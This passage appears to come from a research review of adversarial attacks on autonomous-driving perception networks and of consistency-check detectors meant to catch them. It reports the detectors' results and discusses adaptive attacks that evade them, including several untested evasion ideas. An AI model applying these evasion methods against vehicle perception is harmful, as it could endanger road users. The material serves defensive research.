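Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, defeated another consistency check. It had learned which objects usually appear together, so it treated a speed-limit sign at a junction as suspicious, and it had detected earlier attacks with an AUC above 0.95. They made the object detector misread the target, searched for internal features that the check would accept, and then adjusted the image to produce both those features and the wrong label. In most cases, the attack fooled the object detector more than 85% of the time and passed the check more than 80% of the time.

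An attacker could use the same idea against the edge detector without needing its gradient. They would run a targeted attack towards wrong maps whose edges still fit the photograph, such as a segmentation map with shifted class numbers and a rescaled depth map. Klingner and colleagues attribute their result to a conflict between damaging the outputs and keeping the edges consistent, but these targets largely remove that conflict. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to break their detector since.

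### Comparing overlapping crops

Xiao and colleagues detect attacks on a segmentation network by comparing its outputs on overlapping crops. They cut two squares of 512 by 512 pixels from the image, offset by 32 to 64 pixels, and segment each separately. On a clean image, the two class maps nearly agree where the squares overlap. A perturbation designed for the whole image loses some of its effect in a crop, because a pixel's label also depends on surroundings that the crop cuts off. The researchers measure the agreement as mIoU, average it over several random pairs of squares and compare the average with a threshold.

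On Cityscapes, the AUC against Houdini was between 0.92 and 0.97 with one pair of crops and 1.00 with five pairs. If the images keep their full size of 2048 by 1024 pixels, five pairs add about as much computation as 1.25 passes over the whole image, and 50 pairs add about as much as 12.5 passes.

The attacker can't know which crops the check will choose, so Xiao and colleagues' adaptive attack targets the whole image and a set of randomly chosen crops. It runs for up to about 300 steps, with a root mean square change of up to 15 out of 255. With 50 pairs, the AUC stayed at 1.00 on Cityscapes and at 0.93 or above on BDD100K, another driving dataset. A simpler check, which compares the class maps before and after blurring the image, fell to an AUC of 0 against some adaptive attacks.

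This evaluation is stronger than the one for the edge detector, but one of its targets, giving every pixel the same class, raises doubts. If the attack had succeeded on every crop, the crops would have agreed perfectly and the check would not have detected the attack. An AUC of 1.00 therefore means that the attack failed on the crops, even with a budget about seven times the one Croce and colleagues used to make another network label a whole image "grass". An attack with more steps or a better loss might succeed.

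Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, criticise the crop check because it requires many network runs and was tested only on attacks aimed at a particular class map. Their own detector needs a single run and flags unusual uncertainty in the class probabilities, for example when many pixels are split between several classes. Its accuracy with the best threshold averaged 89.4% over several attacks and five networks. However, they assume that the detector stays secret even if the attacker has the segmentation network. An attacker who knew about it could add a penalty for uncertain predictions. To protect robots, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) also look for attacks within a single segmentation network, using statistics of extracted features.

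### Comparing two networks' lists of objects

Chen and colleagues wanted a check that also notices local changes, which the edge detector may miss. They compare an object detector with a separate instance-segmentation network. Two findings match if their boxes overlap by more than a set amount, such as an IoU of 50%, and their labels agree. The consistency score is

C = 2 · matches / (N(detection) + N(segmentation))

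where each N is the number of objects that network reports. If the networks report 10 and 8 objects and 7 match, C is 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects and 7 still match, C drops to 0.29 and the program raises an alarm.

Chen and colleagues attacked six detectors and five segmentation networks on 1,000 BDD100K images. The table extends the earlier transfer results, for the same PGD attack at ε = 16, to all the attacks on detectors and their effect on the segmentation networks. The values are mAP, averaged over networks with the same encoder. Swin and PVT are transformers.

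| Encoder of the attacked detector | Segmentation with ResNet-50 | Segmentation with ResNet-101 | Segmentation with Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.0 | 20.6 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Swin | 10.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| PVT | 7.0 | 7.8 | 9.7 |

Attacks transferred almost as well between networks with the two different sizes of ResNet as between networks with the same size. Even the least transferable attacks halved the score. But Xiao and colleagues found almost no transfer between segmentation networks of the same design trained from different starting points. Their attacks were designed to make the network output a specific class map, and such attacks are harder to transfer than those meant only to make the output wrong.

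A consistency check works best against attacks that transfer well, because both networks fail but predict different numbers of false objects in different places. When the attack targeted one network in a pair, the check had an AUC above 0.85 for all 30 pairs. It reached 0.999 for the best pairs, in which both networks were based on ResNet and had similar designs. Similar encoders therefore make an attack easier to notice, but they also make it less likely that one output stays usable.

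These results are for strong attacks. At ε = 16, the mAP of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone fell from 30.2 to 0.2. Attacks at ε = 4 still did serious damage, lowering the mAP to 18.7, and Chen and colleagues found that weaker perturbations are harder to detect.

They also attacked both networks at once by maximising the sum of the networks' losses. An adaptive version of this joint attack adds a term for agreement between the networks' candidate objects, with weight β, and gives the two losses a weight of 1 − β.

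| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Average consistency C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On segmentation | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack recovered about half of the lost consistency while still ruining both outputs. Even with β = 0.995, which gives agreement 199 times the weight of the losses, the AUC was 0.95. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, that AUC would mean catching about 75% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

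The AUC fell as β increased, and Chen and colleagues say their agreement term could be improved. An attacker could also accept less damage in exchange for more agreement, since an attack that left the mAP far above 1.2 could still endanger a car. The clean scores in the table match those of a detector with a PVT encoder and a segmentation network with ResNet-50, so the adaptive attack was apparently not tested on the pairs the paper recommends.

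In a road test, a car drove towards a printed stop sign designed to fool only the detector. The detector misread it at 25 and 20 metres, the segmentation network still recognised it, and the program logged an alarm.

An object that vanishes from both lists doesn't lower the score C. If both networks report the same ten objects and an attack hides one of them from both, the remaining nine still match and C stays at 1. The joint attack instead maximised the losses, which can fill the image with false objects that rarely match. Liu and colleagues designed a texture to hide a car from both kinds of network, but nobody seems to have tested a consistency check against it. Chen and colleagues leave the combination of depth and semantic segmentation to future work. A check on those outputs would need a different score, because neither a depth map nor a segmentation map is a list of objects.
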